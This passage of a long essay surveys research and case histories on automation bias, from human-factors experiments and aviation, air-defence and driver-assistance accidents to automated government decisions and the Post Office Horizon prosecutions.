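Other researchers asked whether giving machines more of the work makes their failures worse. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about what was going on and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to also choosing an action.

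An earlier simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two aids for pilots dealing with ice on the wing or tail, which call for different responses. One aid told pilots which surface had iced up, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots made better decisions with either aid when it was right, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel how the aircraft was behaving. The loss was greater with the aid that recommended a response.

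Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) expected more automation to produce more automation bias. In the first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some had no aid. The others had an aid that diagnosed faults, one that also listed the necessary repairs, or one that carried out the repairs once the student agreed. The amount of bias, however, did not depend on which aid the students had. Students had trouble returning to manual work only if they had used the most automated aid.

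In another study they described, people with the most automated aid coped better after it broke down. That aid acted unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time, and people used the time to check its diagnosis. The groups differed in time pressure as well as automation, so the result is hard to interpret, but it suggests that an operator may learn more while waiting to veto a machine than while busy carrying out its instructions.

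### Training people with failures

The life-support simulation also let experimenters observe whether people checked the aid. Each reading was hidden until the participant clicked on it, then stayed visible for ten seconds. Most faults took only two to four readings to confirm. Experimenters could therefore compare the readings each person opened with those needed to confirm the fault, the kind of benchmark Moray and Inagaki had asked for.

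In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used the simulation to test a training method on 24 participants. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail checked significantly more of the necessary readings afterwards, though still not all of them. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the later test, 21% of participants followed it, compared with 75% in a related experiment the same year. These results are too far apart to give a typical rate, but in both experiments the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally checked too little.

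A minority made the error even after opening every reading they needed. From their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues concluded that commission errors can arise in three ways: some people do not finish checking, some see the contradiction but decide to believe the aid, and others look at the contradicting reading without taking it in. The click records alone cannot separate the last two, because they show only which readings people opened.

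Skitka had inferred from her written exercises that people make commission errors because they fail to check. These results largely support her, but they also show why requiring people to open the evidence will not always work. Someone who expects the reading to agree with the aid may think it does even when it doesn't.

Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure affected people more strongly than a period of reliable service, so trainers may need only a few failures to make people more careful. These experiments tested people soon after training, so it is less clear how long the effect lasts. If Parasuraman and Manzey's model is right, months of work without a failure should gradually undo the effect.

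### People who reject good advice

After a single failure, people may also abandon an aid that still performs better than they do. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted that operators often under-use automated aids as well as relying on them too much. In a 2003 study, Dzindolet and four colleagues found that people at first considered a decision aid trustworthy, but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when the aid did not deserve it. An explanation that corrects under-use can therefore also lead to over-reliance.

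Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion*. In some of their experiments, participants predicted how well business-school applicants would do as students. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes more accurately on average. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

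The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The adjustments could make the forecasts a little worse, but participants still did better than those who abandoned the model. Giving people some control over the output may therefore be worthwhile even when it does not improve accuracy.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite. Participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or how high a song would rise in the charts, and could revise them after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they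 had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced national security forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. The participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while aversion appeared in people who had. The comparisons also differed, and a person may prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's but still prefer her own to the algorithm's. Neither study measured automation bias, because giving good advice more weight is usually wise.

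Together they suggest that a person's trust in a machine depends heavily on whether she learns of its mistakes. A forecaster who soon sees the true result may give up a good model too early, and an official who never hears which decisions were wrong may keep trusting a poor one.

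## What aviation, air defence and car makers did with the findings

Airlines were well placed to use this research, because much of it came from their own cockpits. On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after its crew and autopilot worked against each other. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then appointed a team to study how crews and automation interact on modern airliners. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), acknowledged that highly automated aircraft generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. But pilots of every type kept asking the same questions about the automation, such as "What is it doing now?" They also disagreed about whether to switch it off when something unusual happened.

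The team looked for causes in design, training and regulation, because it didn't accept "flightcrew error" as a full explanation. It found that the certification rules dealt mainly with pilots' workload, and said regulators should also assess whether a design induces errors. It wanted airline manuals to state when the autopilot should be on or off, and the industry to study incidents and errors before they led to accidents.

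Uptake was slow. Learmount, an aviation journalist, quoted the team's warning that economic pressure discouraged safety changes that were not strongly tied to an accident. Hansard (1997), the record of the British parliament, shows that the UK regulator was still considering the report's 51 recommendations seven months later. In 2006, the FAA and the industry acknowledged ten years of improvement in design and training and began updating the report, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2006). The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) completed the update, with 29 findings and 18 recommendations, and found that pilots still sometimes relied too much on automated systems. Design review did change, and by 2017 FAA staff were checking new cockpit electronics for features that could lead pilots into error before approving them, according to the Volpe Center's *Composing the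 Go-To Human Factors Guide for Flight Deck Enhancements* (2017).

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. While the captain was resting, one of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

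The French investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) explains why the crew may not have understood what was happening. No message on their displays clearly indicated that the speed readings were inconsistent. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped because the computers treated the data it relied on as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, made the data valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice the pilot reacted by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

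The crew knew that the autopilot had disconnected, so the crash fits Bainbridge's argument about fading skills better than it fits over-trust, which it is often cited as a case of. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. There was probably some disuse too, since crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false. Only the role of the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that shows the pilot how to steer, resembles a commission error. The bars vanished and reappeared several times, and BEA thought they might have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate.

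### Training for surprise

BEA found that the co-pilots had practised stalls only a few times, at low altitude, when they expected the warning and had prepared their response. It recommended regular, compulsory practice in handling stalls by hand, including at high altitude. *Expect the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that the investigators also wanted training to prepare crews for unusual and unexpected events.

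In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. That November it required American airlines to train pilots in full stalls and how to recover from them by 2019. The rule was more a response to a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, after which Congress demanded better stall training, than to Flight 447. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) credits Flight 447 with changes to pilot training and to the rules on airspeed sensors.

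Simulator studies give some support for training pilots with surprises. Casner and colleagues (2013) found that airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented as they were in training, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained one small group of pilots with predictable exercises and another with varied, unpredictable ones, and the second group did better in a later surprise test. It is much harder to establish whether such training has prevented crashes, because these accidents are so rare and because aircraft, sensors and procedures changed over the same years.

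Later accidents revealed problems that practice in hand-flying alone could not solve. In July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco. The pilot had expected the automatic throttle to maintain the aircraft's speed, but his actions had put it in a mode in which it did not. Both more practice in hand-flying and a better understanding of the modes might have helped him.

The Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, had more to do with the manufacturer. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down, and Kahn and colleagues note that it had not explained the change well to pilots. The NTSB found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it classified the hazard. The same weakness had appeared in Flight 447, where the safety case relied on the assumption that a surprised crew would first control the aircraft and then identify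 the fault. The 1996 team had already warned that crews might not use automation as manufacturers expected.

### Patriot and Aegis

Soldiers operating an air-defence system may have only a minute to decide whether to fire. The US Army's Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors towards them. In automatic identification mode, it labels each aircraft or missile friendly, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded radio challenge. In semi-automatic engagement mode, it picks out threats but a person has to order the launch. In automatic engagement mode, it fires unless a person stops it.

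During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were too broad, and an aircraft descending towards the battery could meet them. The Tornado did not answer the battery's radio challenge, probably because of a fault in its equipment. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

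Kahn and colleagues describe how the Army had prepared operators to accept such labels. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because operators have little time to discuss an incoming ballistic missile. Training relied more on rote drills than on judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave operators little reason to question the system. Yet in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the launch against a misidentified aircraft. Researchers concluded that operators who only approve the machine's choice have in effect given it control.

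In a review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software, and also cited the amount of friendly traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen somewhere. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its main communications equipment, so its crew had little independent information to check the label against.

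The Navy's Aegis system has similar automatic functions, but Kahn and colleagues found that the Navy gave people more of the work. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, even when the system could do it alone. A 1991 training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But the manual said that if time was short, sailors had to assume the contact was an enemy.

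Aegis crews have also made fatal errors. In July 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. If they had relied on the display, they might not have fired. One disaster in each service, 15 years apart, can't show which approach is safer, but the comparison does show that crews using the same kind of equipment can form different habits, depending on what their organisation teaches and rewards.

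### Drivers as supervisors

Car makers relied on drivers with no special training to monitor automation. In a partially automated car, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's president tested Autopilot shortly before the first fatal American crash involving it. He wrote in an email, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that he had become so comfortable that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

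In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla drove into the side of a lorry crossing its path. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had let him stay disengaged for long periods. The car monitored his attention by sensing his hands on the steering wheel, and it had detected them for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of automated driving. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls this monitoring method inadequate.

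On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, who had little to do except supervise, had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. At 40 mph a car travels about 100 metres in that time, far more than it needs to stop. But Uber's system relied on the operator for emergency braking, and she began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the collision.

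The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to guard against complacency, as a contributing factor. The human-factors website Visual Expert thought the two should have been swapped, given how much the board had found wrong at Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors had already found no basis for charging the company. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position the "moral crumple zone". As The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame when the whole system fails.

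In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over Flight 447, reversing a 2023 acquittal, and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Both companies have said they will appeal.

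An experiment at Volvo suggests that better monitoring of drivers' hands and eyes will not be enough to prevent crashes. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The experimenters had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, the study's main result, which The Straits Times cites as almost 30%.

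Most of those drivers had apparently expected the car to deal with it. Some may have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt on a test track, so the rate on a public road could be lower. But the result is consistent with the life-support experiments, in which some people opened the reading that contradicted the aid and still followed the aid. A camera that tracks where a driver is looking cannot show whether she realises that she has to act.

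### What the rules require in 2026

In the United States, no federal performance standard covers either partial automation or driver monitoring, according to the NTSB. The board has recommended one since 2020, but it cannot make rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can, and it can also press for recalls. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars. The remedy, a software update, added more prominent alerts and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers could skip the explanation of the update and opt out of some of its safety features. NHTSA opened an investigation into the remedy four months after the recall.

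Courts can make companies pay for weak safeguards without specifying better ones. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, although the driver admitted reaching for his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

Since July 2026 every new car sold in the European Union has needed a system that warns a driver who looks away from the road for too long, whether or not the car can steer itself. A separate United Nations regulation, which European countries apply to driver-assistance systems, requires the car to check that the driver remains engaged. These rules are stricter than the American ones, but they still depend mainly on what sensors can detect of the driver's outward behaviour.

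In early 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise ran into stopped vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and uses a camera to check where they are looking. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB concluded in March 2026 that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). It also found that the monitoring system had missed glances away from the road. One driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. The other was drunk, speeding and using a phone, so better monitoring might have had less effect on him.

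Ford replied that the investigation had found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's customers have driven a billion miles hands-free. Two crashes therefore do not prove that the system is more dangerous than ordinary driving. It is also hard to prove that it is safer, because no federal rule requires such systems to record crash data and manufacturers may not know that the system was on during a crash.

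### Why airlines could use the research

Independent investigation helped airlines, but it cannot explain why they made more progress than car makers, because the NTSB investigates both. The board asked car makers for better driver monitoring in 2017, and nine years later it was still finding their monitoring ineffective. The larger difference is that an aviation regulator can use a finding to change what pilots must do to keep working. Airline pilots need a licence and a qualification for each type of aircraft, and they have to pass regular checks, many of them in a simulator, where they can make mistakes safely. When a regulator adds stall recovery to those checks, every airline pilot has to practise it. Car owners may receive new automation overnight in a software update, with written notes but no test.

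Pilots also report their own mistakes through NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation, which offers them some protection from penalties. The 1996 team used these reports to identify confusion that had not yet killed anyone. Drivers have no equivalent system, and a driver who looks up just in time to avoid a crash has no reason to tell the manufacturer.

Even in aviation, these arrangements can miss a known danger. The BEA noted that the French authorities made about 80 inspections of Air France a year, for 350,000 flights, and that crews generally behaved well when they knew someone was watching. Before 2009 the airline, Airbus and the regulators had exchanged many reports of iced pitot probes. They treated this as an equipment problem and began to replace the probes, relying on the emergency procedure to cover the remaining risk. Crews had repeatedly failed to apply that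 procedure, but nobody treated this as a danger in itself because the incidents had ended without a serious departure from the flight path. Air France first fitted the new probes to an aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

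## Government software presumed to be correct, 1990–2010

By the early 1980s, Dutch officials who awarded student grants could do little more than accept or reject a computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described how power over individual cases passed from such officials to the people who designed the software.

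### Discretion moves to the designers

Dutch grants officers once had wide discretion, the freedom that a law leaves an official to choose between outcomes, because the education ministry regarded a scholarship as a favour. An officer might estimate the income of a shopkeeper who kept poor accounts, or telephone a student to ask how he was getting on. Some of the decisions were arbitrary. Officers gave one girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

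The office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, mainly to store data and print decisions. Printing standard letters required standard categories of decision, and those categories required the same information from every applicant. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. An official considered a student's circumstances only if the student lodged an objection. By 2002 the typing was disappearing, because students entered their own details and the system took income data from the tax authority.

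Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter, and a police officer could let a driver off with a warning. If the driver refused to pay a fine, a prosecutor and then a judge could consider why he had been speeding. After 1990 a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. Nobody looked at the circumstances unless the driver appealed to a prosecutor. Bovens and Zouridis reported that, under the new law, prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine when a driver proved that a road sign was missing. At first the penalty notice did not give the agency's telephone number.

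These agencies still relied on discretion, including that of the software's designers. Designers had to define vague terms and decide how to link one system to another, and their choices determined what thousands of people received. The grants software, for example, applied its programmers' reading of the travel-expense rules to everyone, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. Norway's housing-benefit system also applied its programmers' reading of the rules to everyone.

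Bovens and Zouridis nevertheless thought that computers carried out the law almost perfectly, since a program, unlike an official, cannot look out of the window to see who has a car. They worried more that the software was too rigid and that nobody held its designers to account. They wanted parliament to review how agencies turned statutes into software, perhaps with the national audit office's help. They also wanted agencies to publish their decision trees, and a hardship clause to let people ask for an exception when the rules produced an absurd result.

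Bovens and Zouridis were confident in automated decisions because they assumed that the program followed the law and that its data were right. But they also cited a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson that is hard to reconcile with that confidence. It compared Dutch decisions made with different amounts of computer support, and found that legal quality rose sharply when an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from statutes or policy) supported the whole decision. Most of the errors occurred where the program covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that an office where officials work through a screen might be worse than either full automation or the older system of officials dealing with people at a counter, though this was only one study.

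### Australia's principles of 2004

Australia's Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, tried to settle in advance which decisions a computer should make. Its November 2004 report, *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*, found automated systems across the government, including some that set tax penalties, family payments and veterans' pensions, and one that ranked military officers for promotion. CIO Australia's *Government review finds humans better experts than software* reported that Centrelink, the welfare agency, had carried out about 4.4 million reviews of eligibility and entitlement in one financial year.

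The council saw automation partly as a remedy for human error. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) summarises its reasoning. Modern legislation is so complex that officials are likely to get it wrong, especially when parliament keeps amending it and staff are new, rushed or poorly trained. The Department of Veterans' Affairs had a system that guided officials through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules. In a speech, *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* (2007), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, John McMillan, reported the department's estimate that 30% fewer officers were deciding 30% more claims. That is about 1.9 times as many claims per officer. The department also reported greater consistency, though a program with an incorrectly coded rule would also apply it consistently.

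The council's main test was whether a decision involved discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2019) restates the council's view that systems that make decisions, rather than help officials make them, are generally suitable only for the non-discretionary elements. A program may calculate a pension from a formula in a statute, but it should not decide whether someone is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence. It may list the factors an official has to consider in that decision, but must not constrain the official's choice. The test still guides the drafting of Australian laws, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) lists typical decisions that call for judgement.

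Decisions that involve no discretion can also be hard to automate. *Computer says “no”* (Hogan-Doran, 2017) lists four areas in which the council thought errors could arise when someone applies a statute: scattered provisions, interlocking conditions and exceptions, terms that are hard to interpret, and discretion. For instance, whether two people who share a house are a couple usually has one legally correct answer, so the question is not strictly discretionary, but a program cannot answer it from two matching addresses. The National Welfare Rights Network objected more broadly that no logic tree could cover the infinite variety of human circumstances, CIO Australia reported.

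McMillan, drawing on complaints he had seen, said that officials "tend to believe the answer" a system gives them. If the screen showed that no letter had arrived, staff often trusted it, even when a colleague had failed to record the letter. Other systems merged unrelated files, or recalculated what someone owed whenever new data came in. Some people lost their benefits because of these errors, and other errors could lead to a citizen being held in immigration detention.

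In 2007, 24 government agencies helped to prepare a guide that turned the council's 27 principles into practical advice. As McMillan described it, a system should keep rules from statutes separate from those based only on agency policy, so that a reviewer can see which must prevail. It should record officials' reasons, including why they exercised a discretion as they did. A plain-English audit trail should show every step towards the decision, any changes to the records and which officers had opened them. Staff should be able to check rules and decisions by hand, and the notice sent to the person affected should explain how to appeal.

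These requirements would have let a reviewer find the missing letter if somebody asked for a review. The guide also recommended that every system identify an officer with ultimate responsibility. The Migration Act had already made the minister formally responsible for decisions made by a computer program by treating them as the minister's own, but it did not require anyone to look at them. The guide was advisory and did not prevent Robodebt.

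### Citron and the Colorado benefits system

In *Technological Due Process*, Danielle Citron (2008), then a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued that American administrative law no longer protected people against automated decisions. When an agency makes a general rule, it normally publishes a draft and invites comments. When it applies the rule to one person, it must tell her why and give her a chance to be heard. Citron argued that automated systems make and apply rules at the same time without either protection, because programmers change the rules as they translate them into code.

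Her main example was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state introduced in September 2004 to decide claims for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. Over the next two and a half years, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One made the system refuse Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to a Colorado statute. Caseworkers also had to ask food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, a question that no legislator had approved.

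Programmers could change policy in this way without intending to. They knew software but not welfare law, and they had to reduce many volumes of state rules to conditions that a machine could test. Caseworkers then typed in the answers and received a result. To notice the mistake about cancer patients, a caseworker would have needed to know the Medicaid rules well enough to doubt that result, but the system was partly meant to make such knowledge unnecessary. Governments were also cutting the staff who might have noticed. Citron reported that Florida had cut its welfare department's workforce by 43% after automating benefits, and that Texas expected to cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years.

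Automation could change a policy before anyone wrote the code. Citron cites an advocate who said that computer specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Policies dropped this way never reach public debate, so the public has no chance to object.

Hearings were supposed to catch errors, but Colorado's system kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, so neither a claimant nor the hearing officer could find out which condition she had failed. Citron predicted that the officer would presume the computer was right. She based this on Mosier and Skitka's research on automation bias, and argued that such bias turns a program's suggestion into a trusted final decision.

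Her inference from that research is plausible, but nobody had tested it on hearing officers. The students in Skitka's simulator were operating a joystick and had only seconds to respond, whereas a hearing officer deals with one case at a time and has a claimant telling him that the computer is wrong. But Lyell and Coiera's later review suggests that people can over-trust automation even when they have only one task, if its answer is hard to verify. Decisions in Colorado were almost impossible to verify because there was no audit trail, so even a sceptical hearing officer might have had only the computer's answer to go on.

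An expert who examined the code could help a claimant, but the usual legal test made it hard to get one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, a court weighs what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. Suppose an expert would charge $30,000 to examine a program that wrongly took $2,000 from a claimant. In her case alone, the fee would be fifteen times the money at stake. But if the same faulty rule took $2,000 from each of 500 people, the fee would be only 3% of their combined loss of $1 million. Citron criticised the test because it compares the high fixed cost of understanding a program with the benefit of correcting one decision.

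Her proposed safeguards fall into two groups. Some would make individual hearings fairer:

- Systems should keep an audit trail that records the rules applied at each step, so that the agency can explain its decision.
- Hearing officers should receive training about automation bias and learn that computer decisions can be wrong.
- A hearing officer who relies on a computer's decision should explain in detail why he does so.

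Others would expose a faulty rule before it affected many people:

- Agencies should release the source code and let outsiders examine it.
- They should test the software before and after they introduce it, using cases with known answers.
- They should not automate informal policies that have never gone through public rulemaking, or decisions that call for discretion.

The measures aimed at the software probably had better prospects. Training had only partly helped Skitka's crews, even immediately afterwards, so it might not do much for a hearing officer trained once a year. A tester could enter the file of a cancer patient who clearly qualified for Medicaid and see the system refuse her. Such testing doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance during a hearing, and it also helps people who never appeal.

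### The case for automation

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that critics should compare automated government with the officials an agency actually has, rather than with an ideal official. People get tired, forget things and favour evidence that fits what they already believe, and discussing a decision in a group may make their errors worse. The article's examples include the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven people, although the article does not claim that artificial intelligence would have prevented the disaster.

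Different officials reach markedly different results on American disability benefit claims, and judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race. Coglianese and Lai also cite a study estimating that algorithms could reduce the jailing of people awaiting trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. They add that an agency can correct one program more easily than retrain thousands of employees. They see no general legal barrier to such systems in the United States, provided that administrators use them responsibly and check that each one is likely to outperform current practice.

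Their comparison of the number of errors is the right starting point, but the distribution of errors also matters. Officials who each make a few mistakes will spread them across all kinds of claimants, and a refused applicant may do better with a different official. A program may make fewer mistakes in total and still wrongly refuse every woman with a particular cancer. Someone also has to discover a program's error before it can be easily corrected. The agency may learn of it from complaints, unless it treats the people who complain as mistaken or dishonest.

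### Section 69 and the presumption that a computer works

English law once required some proof that a computer had worked before a court could rely on its records. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party offering a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts it stated had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault could not have affected the document.

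This requirement was easier to meet than it sounds. Someone responsible for operating the computer could meet it by signing a certificate. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence about a shop's tills and said that the witness need not be a computer expert. In 1997 it allowed prosecutors to use a breath-test result even though the machine's clock was more than an hour slow, because the clock did not affect the alcohol measurement.

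The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, proposed in 1997 that parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It argued that the section did not address the main cause of inaccurate computer evidence, which was people entering the wrong data. It accepted the view that most other computer errors were immediately obvious. It also thought that parties would find it harder to comply as systems became more complicated, and that someone who received a printout from another organisation's computer might be unable to prove that the computer had worked. The section was also inconsistent, because it did not apply when an expert witness used the same printout to form an opinion.

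The commission relied on an old common-law presumption in place of section 69, that a mechanical instrument was in working order unless there was evidence that it was not. The prosecution would have to prove that its computer had worked properly only if the defendant could point to evidence of a fault. Parliament repealed section 69 in a 1999 Act, and the repeal took effect in April 2000.

The reform made practical sense because few people dispute a telephone bill or a till receipt, and requiring a witness for each would have wasted a great deal of court time. But one of the commission's reasons, that systems had become too complicated for anyone to say easily whether they worked, was also a reason to demand more proof in disputed cases. And the belief that software errors are obvious does not hold for accounting programs, because their mistakes look like ordinary sums of money.

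### How Horizon shortfalls became convictions

The Post Office was installing such a program in its branches as the law changed. ICL, a computer company owned by Fujitsu, had built Horizon to record every transaction. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as self-employed contractors, had to use it. A conviction typically came about as follows:

1. Staff entered sales, payments and deliveries of cash on the branch's terminal. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch ought to hold.
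2. At the end of an accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, she had a shortfall.
3. The Post Office told her to make up the difference. She could ring a helpline, but she could not start the next accounting period without accepting the figures. Some people who could not pay declared cash that they did not have, so that they could open the next morning.
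4. Post Office auditors counted the cash and found it missing. Managers suspended the sub-postmaster, and the Post Office's own investigators questioned her.
5. The Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions itself, charged her with theft, false accounting or both. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting when prosecutors offered to drop the charge of theft, which was more likely to mean prison.

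Step 3 turned a possible software error into a crime that the defendant appeared to have admitted, because she had signed a false account, even if the money had never existed.

An incident at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how Horizon could report missing money that had never existed. A member of staff was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear when she pressed a key, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. This brought the recorded total to £32,000, so Horizon showed a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu later found more than 100 other instances of the same fault over five years. Most had been noticed because a duplicated delivery leaves a recognisable pattern, but other faults left a figure that nobody in the branch could explain.

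A defendant needed only some evidence of a fault to displace the presumption, but that evidence was hard to get because defendants could not inspect the system. Fujitsu held the log of known errors and the detailed transaction records, and the Post Office, which brought the prosecutions, decided what to request and disclose. Sub-postmasters who rang the helpline were often told that nobody else was having such problems. The Post Office also denied for years that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely, although they could.

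Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, challenged the software. At her trial in 2010 she had an expert witness and repeatedly asked for Fujitsu's records, but the judge refused to stop the case for lack of disclosure. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office wrote that the same engineer had failed to disclose faults he knew about, and that this undermined his evidence in past cases. The Post Office did not tell those convicted about the advice, and they learned of it only years later.

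The reasoning in many of these trials was circular. The shortfall Horizon reported was the only sign that money was missing and also the only sign that Horizon was wrong. A court that presumed the computer was right would treat the shortfall as proof of theft or carelessness. Someone needed to look for evidence outside the system, such as cash in a bank account or a customer's receipt that did not match. The American Act of 1988 required that kind of check after a computer match, but the Post Office often prosecuted without one.

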